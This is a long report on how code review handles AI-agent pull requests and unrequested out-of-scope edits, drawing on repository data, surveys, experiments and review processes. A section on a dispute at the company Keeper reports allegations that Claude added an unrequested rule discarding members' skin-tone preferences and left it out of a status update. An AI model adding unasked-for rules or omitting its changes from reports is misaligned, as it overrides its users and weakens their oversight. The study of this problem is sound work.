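If each developer produces 2.09 times as many pull requests but spends the same number of hours on review, the time available for each pull request falls to 1 ÷ 2.09, or about 48% of what it was. The company's totals give nearly the same result, since pull requests grew 3.1-fold and reviewers 1.5-fold, which roughly doubled the load per reviewer.

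Suppose a reviewer who used to have ten minutes for a pull request now has about 4 minutes and 47 seconds. For the 161 changed lines in the login example, the time per line falls from 3.7 seconds to 1.8. The changes also got longer, and total changed lines per developer rose to about 2.4 times the earlier level, which leaves roughly 42% of the earlier review time for each line.

The company let more pull requests through without a human review, which left more time for the others than spreading reviewers evenly would have. With 68% of pull requests reviewed by a human instead of 89%, the same total hours would give each of them about 63% of its former review time. He and colleagues did not measure review hours, so these estimates of review time assume that total hours stayed constant.

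The comment counts fit that assumption fairly well. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month before and after the target, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. For every 100 pull requests before the target, 39 had a written human comment and 61 did not. The same company later produced about 310, of which about 65 had a comment and 245, around four times as many as before, did not.

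The growth in approvals without comment suggests that more unrelated edits are going unchallenged, because a reviewer who objects to one would normally have to write something. However, an approval without comment can also follow a careful reading, especially of a small change.

Human review did not get faster either. Before the increase, one in ten pull requests with a written human review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to near 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because fewer pull requests went through this slower review.

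When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review and drew 9% more human comments. This is easier to explain by workload than by growing trust in AI. The company studied had unlimited access to AI tools and a public target, so its experience may be more extreme than most companies'.

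The shift to automated review affects who reads scope warnings. At the end of the study, 84% of pull requests had an automated review and 68% had a human one, so at least 16% had only an automated review. If an automated reviewer objected to the log-file line in one of those, the developer who wanted the login fix merged would probably be the only person to read the warning.

Automated review does not necessarily save people time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that maintainers' overall workload from pull requests rose after projects adopted Copilot as a reviewer. Contributors also opened many more pull requests in the first month, which may explain part of the increase.

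### What flat revert rates can show

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality to match the drop in human review. The merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and so did the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work. Reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests overall grew faster, to 1.8 times by the same method. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature.

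These results are reasonable evidence against a surge in changes so harmful that developers quickly had to undo them. A stable merge rate is weaker evidence, because the company had made its review more lenient and automatic, so the same code could have become easier to merge.

Flat reverts show very little about unrelated edits. If a team restored the 30-day log setting by hand, the repair would probably count as an ordinary fix rather than a revert, and if it came a month later, it would fall outside the 14-day check. Nobody would revert the 120 reformatted lines, even if a reviewer had objected to them.

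The revert rate would also barely change if unrelated edits became much more common, so a company that looked only at that rate would see little sign of the increase. Suppose a company has 20 reverts among every 1,000 pull requests it merges. If the number containing an unrelated edit triples from 50 to 150, and one such edit in 100 is bad enough to cause a revert, the expected number of reverts rises from 20 to 21.

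## What reviewers and maintainers report: surveys, interviews and documented cases

At the company that doubled its pull requests, about half of the pull requests had a human approval and no written comment. The records don't show whether those reviewers read carefully, skimmed, or noticed something they disliked and approved the change anyway. Researchers can ask them in surveys and interviews, although people may misremember how they reviewed or make it sound more careful than it was.

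### Slop and burnout in open-source projects

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers about generative AI. Its *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* (2026) reports that 59% of maintainers said contributions had grown since generative AI arrived, as did 69% of those on large projects. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were "AI slop", and the estimate for large projects was 31%.

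These percentages are impressions, and respondents may not have meant the same thing by "slop". In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, Carter describes it as submissions that are both low-quality and AI-generated. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* says the same estimate covers changes that are "low quality or AI-generated", which would include good work by an agent. Carter leads the foundation's research, so her wording is probably closer to what the survey asked. Neither account separates unrelated edits from other faults. Maintainers might disagree about whether the 120 reformatted lines make the login fix slop or just add some clutter to a good fix.

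Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors worried most about burnout, while those on smaller projects still worried most about code quality. Carter reports that 64% of maintainers on large projects said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened review cycles. She adds that reviewers increasingly see submissions that look clean at first but lack coherence, proper testing or an understanding of the project's architecture.

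People who use AI also estimated that it cut the time they spend reviewing by more than 40%. Cycles can still get longer if there is more to review. For example, a reviewer who takes six minutes per pull request instead of ten will spend 20% more time in total if the number of pull requests doubles.

Maintainers in the survey mostly check AI-assisted code by relying on contributors they know or reading the code themselves, and about a quarter have no check at all, according to Help Net Security. Three in four use AI tools to help vet submissions, usually to summarise a change or look for logic bugs. Neither use is a good way to catch unrelated edits. A summary of the login pull request might list the shorter log retention next to the new timeout as if both belonged there, and a search for logic bugs might not flag the retention change because keeping logs for 7 days isn't a logic bug.

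Trusting a known contributor has a similar weakness, because the contributor may not have written the code. About one in five contributors never disclose their AI use. Six in ten said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, but that figure may be too high, because most people know maintainers want that answer.

The survey had only 234 respondents, so its results for subgroups are rough. If 60 of them maintained large projects, for example, the margin of error on the 64% would be about 12 percentage points. Respondents also chose to take part, and the Linux Foundation offered them a discount on its training courses. Maintainers with strong complaints may have been more likely to respond.

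Conditions can also change quickly. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, said in 2025 that it was overwhelmed by AI slop in its security reports. By April 2026, he was saying that the slop had stopped and the project was receiving many very good reports, nearly all written with AI's help. These were vulnerability reports, so pull requests may not have improved in the same way.

### What reviewers at one company say

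Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, studied a large, unnamed multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review loads. They then sent a survey to 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented on code there and received 2,590 usable responses (about 9%).

The survey asked reviewers how often they encountered certain problems and whether each problem had become more or less common since authors began using AI. The last two columns of the table below come from smaller groups of 242 to 317 people.

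| Problem | Met at least half the time | More common now | Less common now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The pull request did something unimportant or unnecessary | 26% | 38% | 25% |
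| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The author's changes did not address my comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |

The rise in unnecessary pull requests could be chance, but the other differences between the last two columns are statistically significant.

These answers support the idea that larger changes and pressure to hurry make reviews shallower. One interviewee said that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Among reviewers, 56% also said review drained them more than it used to, while 24% disagreed. This reported fatigue fits the modest fall in comments that Yu and colleagues measured on GitHub.

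Reviewers' answers about explanations were more mixed. They said descriptions now lack context less often, but authors more often fail to explain their changes. This may be because AI models are writing fuller descriptions for authors who know less about the code. One interviewee described asking authors why they had done something and being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

A full description can make the log-file line look deliberate, even though the developer may not have known the line was there. But if the developer admits this when asked, the reviewer learns that nobody requested the edit.

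One interviewed developer said that AI models tend to add things the project won't need, and that a reviewer can't tell whether the author intended them. The developer asks in a comment whether such an addition was deliberate, which is close to a scope warning, and the answer is often no. The developer called these additions a maintenance burden, which suggests that some stay in the code, but did not say how often authors removed them after being asked.

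Interviewees complained that authors, or the agents working for them, increasingly failed to incorporate feedback properly. In the survey, however, more people said this had become less common than said it had become more common. Newman and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the interviewees were senior developers with unusually heavy review loads, while the survey respondents were a random sample.

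The survey better reflects a typical reviewer's experience, but it may understate the share of pull requests affected. Suppose nine reviewers each handle 5 pull requests a week and find that authors ignore their comments on 10% of them. A tenth reviewer handles 55 and finds the same on 30%. The average across the ten reviewers is 12%, but authors ignore comments on 21% of the 100 pull requests.

Some reviewers don't write down all their objections. Asked how they cope with the volume, 57% of 616 respondents said they were selective about what they paid attention to within a pull request, and 38% said they were selective about which comments they left and avoided commenting on less serious issues. Reviewers are likely to consider reformatted code less serious, so some probably notice an unrelated edit, decide it isn't worth an argument and approve the change. Anyone who later studied the pull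 request would find no scope warning and might wrongly conclude that the reviewer had missed the edit.

Of the reviewers surveyed, 71% also agreed that they now focus more on larger questions such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a pull request solves the right problem. This should help with some unrelated edits, such as a feature nobody requested. It may not help with a single changed setting, because a reviewer can confirm that the pull request fixes the login timeout without checking that it does nothing else.

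### Automated comments that authors leave alone

Of the respondents who answered questions about AI review, 45% said that at least half the time authors did not engage with AI-generated comments. The 45% is a share of respondents, not of comments. Taken literally, the answers fit an average rate of non-engagement as low as about 23%, if those respondents saw it exactly half the time and the others never did, or as high as about 73%, if those respondents always saw it and the others saw it just under half the time.

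Many of these comments may not have needed an answer. Only 23% of survey respondents said that, at least half the time, they saw unanswered comments that the reviewer thought needed a response. Authors may also have read a comment and rejected it without replying.

Respondents described their own behaviour much more favourably. When they saw AI-generated comments on pull requests they were reviewing, 89% said they had checked whether the comments were valid, and only 4% said they mostly ignored them. Part of the gap may arise because reviewers are looking for problems, while authors want to merge. But people also tend to notice when they are careful and when others are careless, so actual behaviour probably falls between the two sets of answers.

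Interviewees suggested why authors might stop reading review comments. One said the first versions of the company's review bot were so noisy that people would naturally ignore them. Another said that authors who see an automated review may assume no person has looked at the code. Authors could also ignore a human reviewer's comments if the reviewer posts them through an AI tool and the author mistakes them for the tool's output.

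Respondents had good reasons to be cautious about the AI comments. 54% said the comments missed important issues at least half the time, 42% saw nitpicking that often, and 35% saw inaccurate comments that often. One interviewee had seen people introduce problems by accepting an AI suggestion that sounded sensible but made no sense. Engaging more with AI comments would therefore not always be better.

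Forty-six percent of reviewers also worried at least half the time that their review had been insufficient because they had relied on AI. This worry may not reflect the quality of their reviews, since a conscientious reviewer who checks everything may worry more than a careless one. Newman and colleagues report helpful strategies for the other main difficulties with AI review, but none for overreliance.

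The survey found no sign that AI review makes the volume easier to manage. Respondents reported no less difficulty keeping up if they had used AI for review, used it more often, had seen AI-generated comments or saw them more often. Those who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

AI review may still have helped. Developers with the longest queues have the most reason to try it. One interviewee, who had built a review agent because reviewing could have filled eight hours a day, might have been further behind without it. Among users, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. A survey at one point in time can't show how the same people would have coped without AI.

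### Three explanations from practitioners' writing

Newman and colleagues asked people at one company. Agarwal and colleagues, whose repository figures showed more agent pull requests getting a human review, also built a theory from practitioners' public writing. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, removed those that weren't about code review, and sampled 3,100 of the rest from 2025 and 2026.

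An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. It did this from three viewpoints: a neutral one, one focused on ways AI might weaken review, and one focused on ways AI might strengthen it. The researchers then used the labels to build a diagram of causes and effects by hand. It contains 26 factors, such as review load and code quality, and 67 relationships between them. Each arrow means that practitioners believe a rise in one factor will raise or lower another.

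Three of the theory's paths could explain why an unrelated edit gets through. The simplest is that reviewers skim when more code is waiting, so a higher review load reduces review depth, the attention a reviewer gives a change. Load also acts indirectly, because long periods of it wear reviewers down and make them less willing to do the job well. In the third path, spending a larger part of the day on review lowers motivation too. If that is right, giving reviewers more hours would help less than one might expect, since someone in a fifth hour of reading diffs is unlikely to examine the log-file line as carefully as in the first.

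Unrelated edits can also get merged because the code looks good. Agents' code is often tidy and conventional, and practitioners say that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". The reviewer then approves the code sooner and with less attention. In the login example, the new log-file default would probably follow the project's style perfectly, without the clumsiness that might have made the reviewer stop.

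Suspicion has the opposite effect on some practitioners, who treat an agent's code as the work of an overconfident junior developer and read every line. This takes longer but catches more problems. The same tidy code could get less attention from one reviewer and more from another, which may be one reason why studies of tone and comment counts have not clearly shown how vigilant reviewers are towards agents.

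The path most directly relevant to scope starts with lost intent. A reviewer can ask a human author what each part of the code is for. According to the theory, an agent's code often has no such reasoning behind it, which makes review slower, less pleasant and less effective. Even a fully attentive reviewer would be less effective, because they have no standard to judge the code against. The log-file line is an example, since its purpose can't be read from the diff.

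The survey by Newman and colleagues only partly supports this. Authors seem less able to explain their changes, but reviewers reported no clear difference in how often they lacked the reasoning they needed to review effectively. The theory may also be too pessimistic in saying that there is nobody to ask when the question is about scope, because the developer who set the task should at least remember what they asked for, even though they may not understand the agent's code.

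The roughly three thousand documents are not all independent evidence for these explanations. Many of the writers repeat each other, some sell review tools, and AI may have written some of the posts. Agarwal and colleagues present their diagram as a theory for others to test, and say that other researchers could have drawn a different one from the same material. Practitioners' impressions can also become outdated. A claim made in summer 2025 that most agent code is merged without human review would have been right about public repositories then, but wrong by early 2026.

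### The Keeper dispute

In November 2026, Keeper, a dating app company that uses AI to match people, published an unusually detailed account of a code edit that it says nobody wanted. Its chief executive, Jake Kozloski, accused Anthropic's AI model Claude of secretly rewriting some of the company's code. According to the Indian business newspaper Mint, he said that Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone, and that Keeper discovered this during an audit with Google's Gemini 4 Neon model.

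A timeline reconstructed from an engineer's Claude sessions, Slack messages and pull request history begins on 20 October. Keeper's head of machine learning asked for members' ethnicities to go into the matching model to make it more accurate. About 30 minutes later, a sub-agent described as a "Claude critic" extended an existing restriction so that it also covered skin tone. (A sub-agent is a second AI process that an agent starts for part of a job, in this case apparently to criticise the work.)

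On 22 October, Claude allegedly recorded that the restriction would stay unless the team lead approved a change. It then left skin tone out of a short Slack update for the company's leaders. That evening, it reportedly told the engineer that its approach was to keep members' skin-tone preferences. HeadTopics' *Keeper CEO Accuses Anthropic AI of Sabotaging Dating Matchmaking Code* gives a slightly different version, in which Claude said it would keep the preferences by default and drop them only if they hurt performance.

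Kozloski shared a production commit, co-authored by Claude Opus 5.5, that made skin tone a protected field. He also shared a test in which the code removed a member's preference for light skin and blue eyes, although the member had marked it as very important. He said the change affected about 6.5% of members.

If this account is accurate, the edit was out of scope. Keeper had asked for the model to include more information about appearance, and the model would have worked without a rule that discarded some of it. There may be good ethical or legal reasons to keep skin tone out of a matching system, but those would have been reasons to ask the team before changing what the product did.

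In the login example, a reviewer objects to the agent's edit and a maintainer merges it anyway. At Keeper, by contrast, the agent that was supposed to criticise the work appears to have made the edit, and the reported objections came only after the code was in production. Mint mentions no human reviewer who questioned the rule before then. The case is therefore evidence that edits can go unnoticed, but little evidence about how often or why people overrule warnings.

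The alleged note of 22 October also let the new rule stand unless a person approved its removal, when a person should have had to approve the rule before it took effect. The update that might have prompted someone to approve its removal didn't mention skin tone.

Edwin Arbus, who works at Anthropic, replied on X that Claude makes mistakes but that the company had not trained it to sabotage work. He said some of the reports resembled what Anthropic calls "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. He added that the company had seen similar behaviour in several models, including Opus 5.5, and advised users to ask Claude to review and remove its own rules. Arbus accepted that Claude can behave in roughly this way, but he didn't confirm Keeper's version of events.

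Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, argues more broadly that AI companies build models that make assumptions and carry on because users dislike agents that keep stopping to ask questions. On a long task, the model then makes many small decisions without telling the user. Users see initiative when they agree with these decisions, but may see incompetence or sabotage when they disagree. Breunig expects Claude to fall back on its training defaults where privacy, copyright or regulation is involved, which could explain a rule about skin tone.

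He bases this partly on his own work. During his experiments, a passing remark could lead Claude to change many variables in the next run without telling him. He largely solved the problem by writing instructions that made it change one thing at a time. He had similar trouble with other companies' models, GPT and GLM, so there is less need to explain the behavior by a motive peculiar to Claude. This is one person's experience, and he says he can't judge what happened to others.

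Breunig also explains why people were ready to suspect sabotage. Anthropic had earlier decided to limit one model's machine-learning abilities in ways that users couldn't see, and reversed the decision after criticism. But for the new claims of sabotage, he had seen only screenshots and second-hand accounts, not a full record of an agent's session or a repeatable experiment.

Much of Keeper's account therefore remains unverified. Kozloski offered to show his screen live to independent researchers, but he had not released logs to support the further claim that Claude had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. The production commit is the strongest evidence because it shows what the code did, though it doesn't show why Claude wrote it.

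An admission or denial of sabotage from Claude would be weak evidence of its intent. Breunig points out that a model will usually apologise when an annoyed user confronts it, even if its choice was good.

### Public threads and private decisions

Keeper's timeline required three kinds of record, and an outsider reading a public pull request usually has only one of them. The pull request shows the comments and code changes, but usually not the developer's instructions to the agent or any conversation in a chat program. If a maintainer merges the log-file line after a warning, the thread may show nothing in between. The maintainer might have ignored the warning or spent ten minutes discussing it with the developer on Slack.

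The celestia-core and agoric-sdk threads both show a response to a scope warning, but neither documents a maintainer merging a flagged edit unchanged.

A thread showing that a maintainer merged a flagged, unrelated edit would prove that this can happen, which is already clear from GitHub's rules. It wouldn't show how often it happens, because people share the cases that surprise or annoy them. A maintainer who reads a warning about reformatted lines, decides they are harmless and merges them has little reason to write about it. Even a large collection of such threads would leave out the reviewers in the survey who saw a minor problem and chose not to comment.

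## Experiments with human reviewers: how warnings and the layout of a change affect what they catch

In an experiment, researchers can plant a fault in the code and see who reports it, so they don't have to guess what reviewers who didn't comment noticed. They can also show the same code to different people in different ways, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than repository records do. No published experiment appears to have planted an unrequested edit in agent-written code to see whether reviewers catch it, or to have varied how many pull requests are waiting. The closest recent experiment tested how people read code that they believed an AI had written.

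### Code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations while they reviewed four short Python files as if they were pull requests. The code came from human-written projects that predate ChatGPT, and the researchers added faults to it. In two of the files, one or two passages had a label naming a fictional AI tool and giving the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers rotated the labels, so each passage was labelled for some participants but not others.

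Participants looked longer at labelled passages. The label added about 5 seconds to the usual 15 for a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex one of 25 lines. It made little difference for very short passages. Participants' eyes moved in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equal thoroughness. Step length is an indirect measure of thoroughness, since someone who pauses longer on a line may be thinking harder about it. The researchers did not score whether participants found the faults, so their results don't show whether the extra time helped.

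The prompt may matter more for spotting out-of-scope edits, because a reviewer has to compare the code with what was requested. Fourteen of the 32 participants said they used the prompt, but only seven of them treated it as a requirement to check the code against without being told to. One participant said that odd code from a person probably has a reason behind it, while the same code from an AI looks suspicious. A label might therefore make a reviewer less likely to assume there is a good reason for the log-file line. But in this experiment the label marked a few passages within a file. If an agent wrote the whole diff, the label applies to every line and can't draw attention to any one of them.

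### Starting from someone else's comments

Spadini and colleagues (2020) tested whether an existing comment about one bug affects which bugs a reviewer finds. Their 85 participants, 57 of them practitioners, each reviewed Java code with or without such a comment. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) reports that the comment reminded reviewers of a kind of bug they don't usually look for and did not make them miss other kinds. Spadini and colleagues had expected reviewers to look for similar bugs and miss different ones. A scope warning about the log-file line might likewise prompt a reviewer to check for other unrelated edits, although the experiment did not test comments about scope.

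Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave reviewers a whole review to start from. Their 29 participants, all with professional experience, produced 72 reviews of small, complete Java and Python programs rather than diffs. The researchers had planted 48 issues in them, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors.

A third of the reviews started from scratch, and another third started from a review written by ChatGPT using GPT-4. The rest started from a review that the researchers wrote to cover every planted issue. They had ChatGPT rephrase it and told participants it was automated.

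| Result | No review provided | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

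Reviewers helped by ChatGPT produced longer reviews but did not find more of the planted issues. Two developers from outside the experiment rated the additional issues ChatGPT raised as less severe than the planted ones.

On average, ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues. If participants had kept those and found half of the remaining 58%, as people working alone did, they would have reached about 71%. They reached only 50%, which suggests that they searched less when they were given a review. The 71% may be too high, because the issues ChatGPT missed could also have been harder for people to find.

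Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers concentrate on the places an automated review points to. Each participant commented on about as many lines with an automated review as without one, but participants who had one tended to comment on the same lines as one another. This offers some support for the conclusion, though it shows only where people commented, not where they looked. A project that relies on a second reviewer to catch what the first missed would lose some of that benefit if both started from the same automated review.

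In the login example, an automated review that discusses only the timeout code could make a person less likely to examine the log-file line. If the review flags the line, the person would probably agree. Participants kept an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 issues in ChatGPT's reviews and nearly all of the issues in the complete reviews. But a comment stayed in the review unless the participant deleted it, and keeping it didn't require anyone to fix the code or delay a release, so the high rate of agreement is poor evidence that a maintainer would delay a merge.

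These results may also be out of date. The AI help in this experiment came from GPT-4, with a one-sentence prompt asking for a detailed review, and current tools may miss less. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless states as a general finding that AI help increases the number of minor issues raised but not the number of serious ones.

### Whether an automated review saves time

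Reviews took longer on average when participants had an automated review, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 time measurements as faulty. The experiment is stronger evidence that automated reviews don't save much time than that they slow reviewers down. Participants had to read each comment and check it against the code, even when all the comments were correct.

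Larger trials in everyday work have had mixed results. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial from autumn 2024 in which an AI model wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. When reviewers could see the patches, they spent 5.5% longer looking at changes, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the AI's work too. Collapsing the patches for reviewers and showing them only to authors removed the delay.

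*Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant cut the average duration of a review by 23.09%. Duration can include time spent waiting, so reviewers may not have spent 23% less time reading. Faster reviews are an improvement only if reviewers still catch the same problems, and the summary gives no figures on that.

### One mixed pull request or two separate ones

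*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test of tangled changes. Twelve professional developers and 16 graduate students reviewed human-written changes to a small Java game. The changes, about 100 lines in seven files, gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour and refactored a method that all the enemies used. Half the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received two pull requests, one for each purpose. The researchers planted three defects, so each group of 14 had 42 chances to find one.

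| Result | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Separating the changes did not help people find more defects. The group with the mixed pull request found three more, which could be chance, but there were too few participants to rule out a useful effect from separation. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts that effect between 0.8 fewer and 0.4 more defects found per reviewer. In an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, 18 students did better on review tasks when the changes were separate, and took about as long.

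Of these four results, only false alarms differed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.03). That difference is also fragile, because it rests on seven comments and the researchers did not adjust for having run several tests. A plausible explanation is that people with separate pull requests understood the code better before objecting to it, since screen recordings showed that they opened more of the related files.

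Both changes in this experiment were legitimate work, and participants were asked to look for functional errors. The results therefore concern the effect of mixing two changes, and reviewers might react differently to an edit that nobody requested. Some people with the mixed version objected to its scope without being prompted. One wrote, "Please make different commit for these two features." Di Biase and colleagues don't report how many people made such comments. Two distinct features are also easier to notice than a changed default among 120 reformatted lines.

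### Files at the top and bottom of the list

Fregnan and colleagues tested whether people catch fewer bugs in the files they see last. They had 106 participants, 72 of them software developers, review a human-written Java change of five files in an online tool resembling common review software. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped the two files for about half the participants. One bug was a condition that left out a case described in the documentation. The other was a missing "break" statement, so the program continued into code meant for a different case.

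When the faulty condition was in the first file, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it. When it was in the last file, 18 of 50 (36%) did, a drop of 25 percentage points. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64% lower odds, where odds are the number of people who found the bug divided by the number who missed it. For the missing "break", 52% of people found it in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance.

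Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet 73% said the position of the faulty condition had not influenced whether they found it, so reviewers probably can't be relied on to correct for the effect of file order themselves.

The log-file line is more like the faulty condition than like the missing "break". Many programmers recognise a missing "break" on sight, even in code they don't fully follow. The faulty condition looked fine unless the reviewer compared it with the documentation, and one person who missed it said "there was not anything obviously wrong with the code". The log-file default also looks fine unless the reviewer compares it with the task. GitHub lists files alphabetically by default, so an important setting can come last because of its file name.

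Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for a similar pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. Later bug fixes involved 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in 30th. The difference is small, and position may not be the cause, since alphabetical order tends to put different kinds of files in different places.

The number of files was more clearly associated with reviewers' attention. Each additional file in a pull request was associated with about 8.7% lower odds that any particular file would receive a comment. If that rate holds, ten more files would mean about 60% lower odds. An agent that edits ten unrelated files might therefore reduce scrutiny of the files the task required it to change, although these data are again observational.

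### From one careful review to a long queue

Participants in these experiments had far more time than a busy maintainer. The 161 lines in the login example would take about 23 minutes to review at the pace of the people who reviewed the mixed pull request in di Biase and colleagues' experiment, and a queue of forty similar pull requests would take more than 15 hours. Fregnan and colleagues also excluded people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the task. This sensibly removed participants who weren't trying, but it also removed the behaviour most like a hurried approval.

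Even with this much time, participants without an automated review missed about half of the planted faults. A hurried maintainer might miss more. But most participants were new to the code, and a maintainer who knows the project well may spot a wrong setting immediately.

The size of each effect could also differ in practice. If attention runs out during a review, reviewers who are already tired should miss even more in the files listed last. But maintainers who know the project may go straight to the files they consider risky. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order. Di Biase and colleagues suggest that someone who reviews many pull requests a day might find fewer defects in mixed changes, but they did not test this.

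Starting from an automated review was new to some participants in 2024 but is now common. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 93% of respondents had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counts 5,350 agent pull requests on GitHub with a human reviewer, and an agent also took part in reviewing 4,034 of them (75%). Daily exposure could weaken the effect Tufano and colleagues observed if people have learned to ignore the tool because of noisy comments, or strengthen it if the tool has usually been right.

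The experiments are least informative about the decision to merge. Participants lose nothing by reporting a fault, but a maintainer who objects to the log-file line may have to leave users with a broken login page until someone responds. To test that decision, researchers could give maintainers a queue of agent pull requests containing planted unrelated edits, attach a scope warning to a random half of the requests, and record which edits the maintainers merge.

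## Review processes that keep unrelated edits out, and the evidence for each

Teams have changed how they review agents' work without waiting for such an experiment. Some write down what the agent may change, some use software to select which pull requests need a person's approval, and some limit how many pull requests a contributor can have open. Researchers have tested whether a few of these measures keep out unrelated edits. The evidence for the others is mostly what companies and open-source projects report about their own practice, often after changing several things at once.

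### A written scope for the task

A written scope lists what the agent may change and what it should leave alone. For the login fix, it could be: "Make the login timeout longer. Change only the login code and its tests. Don't reformat existing lines or change other settings."

Writing down the limits of a task takes a minute or two, and there is some evidence that it helps. In tests by Qu and colleagues, stating what the user consented to lowered the rate of overeager actions, although the size of the effect varied a lot. Written rules made almost no difference in tests by Do and colleagues, possibly because those rules described good working habits rather than the limits of a particular task.

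Restricting the agent's tools worked better in the same tests, especially where the agent could not bypass the restrictions. A team that wants an agent to edit only the login code should therefore block edits to other files where possible. The drawback is that the agent has to stop and ask when a fix needs a file nobody expected.

A written scope also helps reviewers, who can't see from the diff what the developer requested. The pull request has to include the request in the developer's own words, because an agent's summary may describe unrelated edits as part of the job. The scope also has to be up to date. If the developer tells the agent halfway through to shorten log retention as well, a reviewer with the old scope will object to an edit the developer wanted.

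### Comparing each hunk with the scope

A program can compare the diff with the written scope and label each hunk as requested, needed for the request, or unrelated. If the project makes the result a required status check, an unrelated hunk blocks the merge.

One way to find unrelated edits is to remove each hunk in turn and rerun the tests for the login fix. If they still pass, the fix probably didn't need that hunk. This would catch the log-file line and the reformatting, but it would also flag useful code that no test covers. With 20 hunks and tests that take ten minutes, the check would take more than three hours of computing. It would also have to remove some hunks together, such as an import and the code that uses it.

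Asking an AI model to judge each hunk is faster, but the model's accuracy is uncertain. The two models that Tian and colleagues used to label refactorings disagreed on at least 12% of them, judging by each model's totals.

Even an accurate checker would raise many false alarms, because most hunks are in scope. Suppose 10 of 200 hunks are unrelated, and the checker catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 190. About half of its warnings would then be false. If every warning blocks a merge, people may soon get used to dismissing them.

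Anthropic's Claude Code team, which develops the company's coding agent, already runs an automated reviewer that makes a similar comparison. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), a company post summarised by the Japanese technology site @IT, describes the team's process. The reviewer checks the diff against the rest of the repository and the intent stated in the pull request. Comparing the diff with the developer's original request would be safer, since the agent may have written the stated intent.

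People can also compare the diff with the task, but standard advice may omit this step. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes a ten-minute routine covering weakened tests, duplicate functions, security and one critical path through the code. It has no step for checking each part of the diff against the request. A reviewer who followed it on the login fix would trace the timeout code carefully and might never think about the log files.

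### Splitting a mixed change into commits that each run

When a pull request already contains unrelated edits, someone can still separate them. GitHub's routine includes advice to ask for a smaller pull request when, for example, the diff touches more than five unrelated files or the reviewer can't describe its purpose in one sentence. The login pull request might touch only two or three files, too few to meet the first criterion, and it fails the one-sentence test only if the reviewer has noticed the log-file line.

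Software can also split a change into separate commits, which researchers call commit untangling. The main difficulty is that some edits depend on each other. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that adjusts a logging level and also switches a program to a new storage system. The switch requires edits to both the list of available systems and the default choice. A commit with only one of these edits would leave a default that is not on the list, and the program would crash, so the two must stay together. The logging change can have its own commit.

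Their tool, RucTangle, handles such dependencies in three steps.

1. An AI agent sorts the patch's edits by purpose and proposes an ordered list of commits, each with a message explaining it.
2. The tool confirms that every edit appears in exactly one commit. It then applies the commits one by one and checks after each that the project's tests can load.
3. If a version fails this check, the tool tries a different order. If that doesn't work, the agent gets up to two attempts to regroup the edits. As a last resort, the tool merges neighbouring commits until the code runs.

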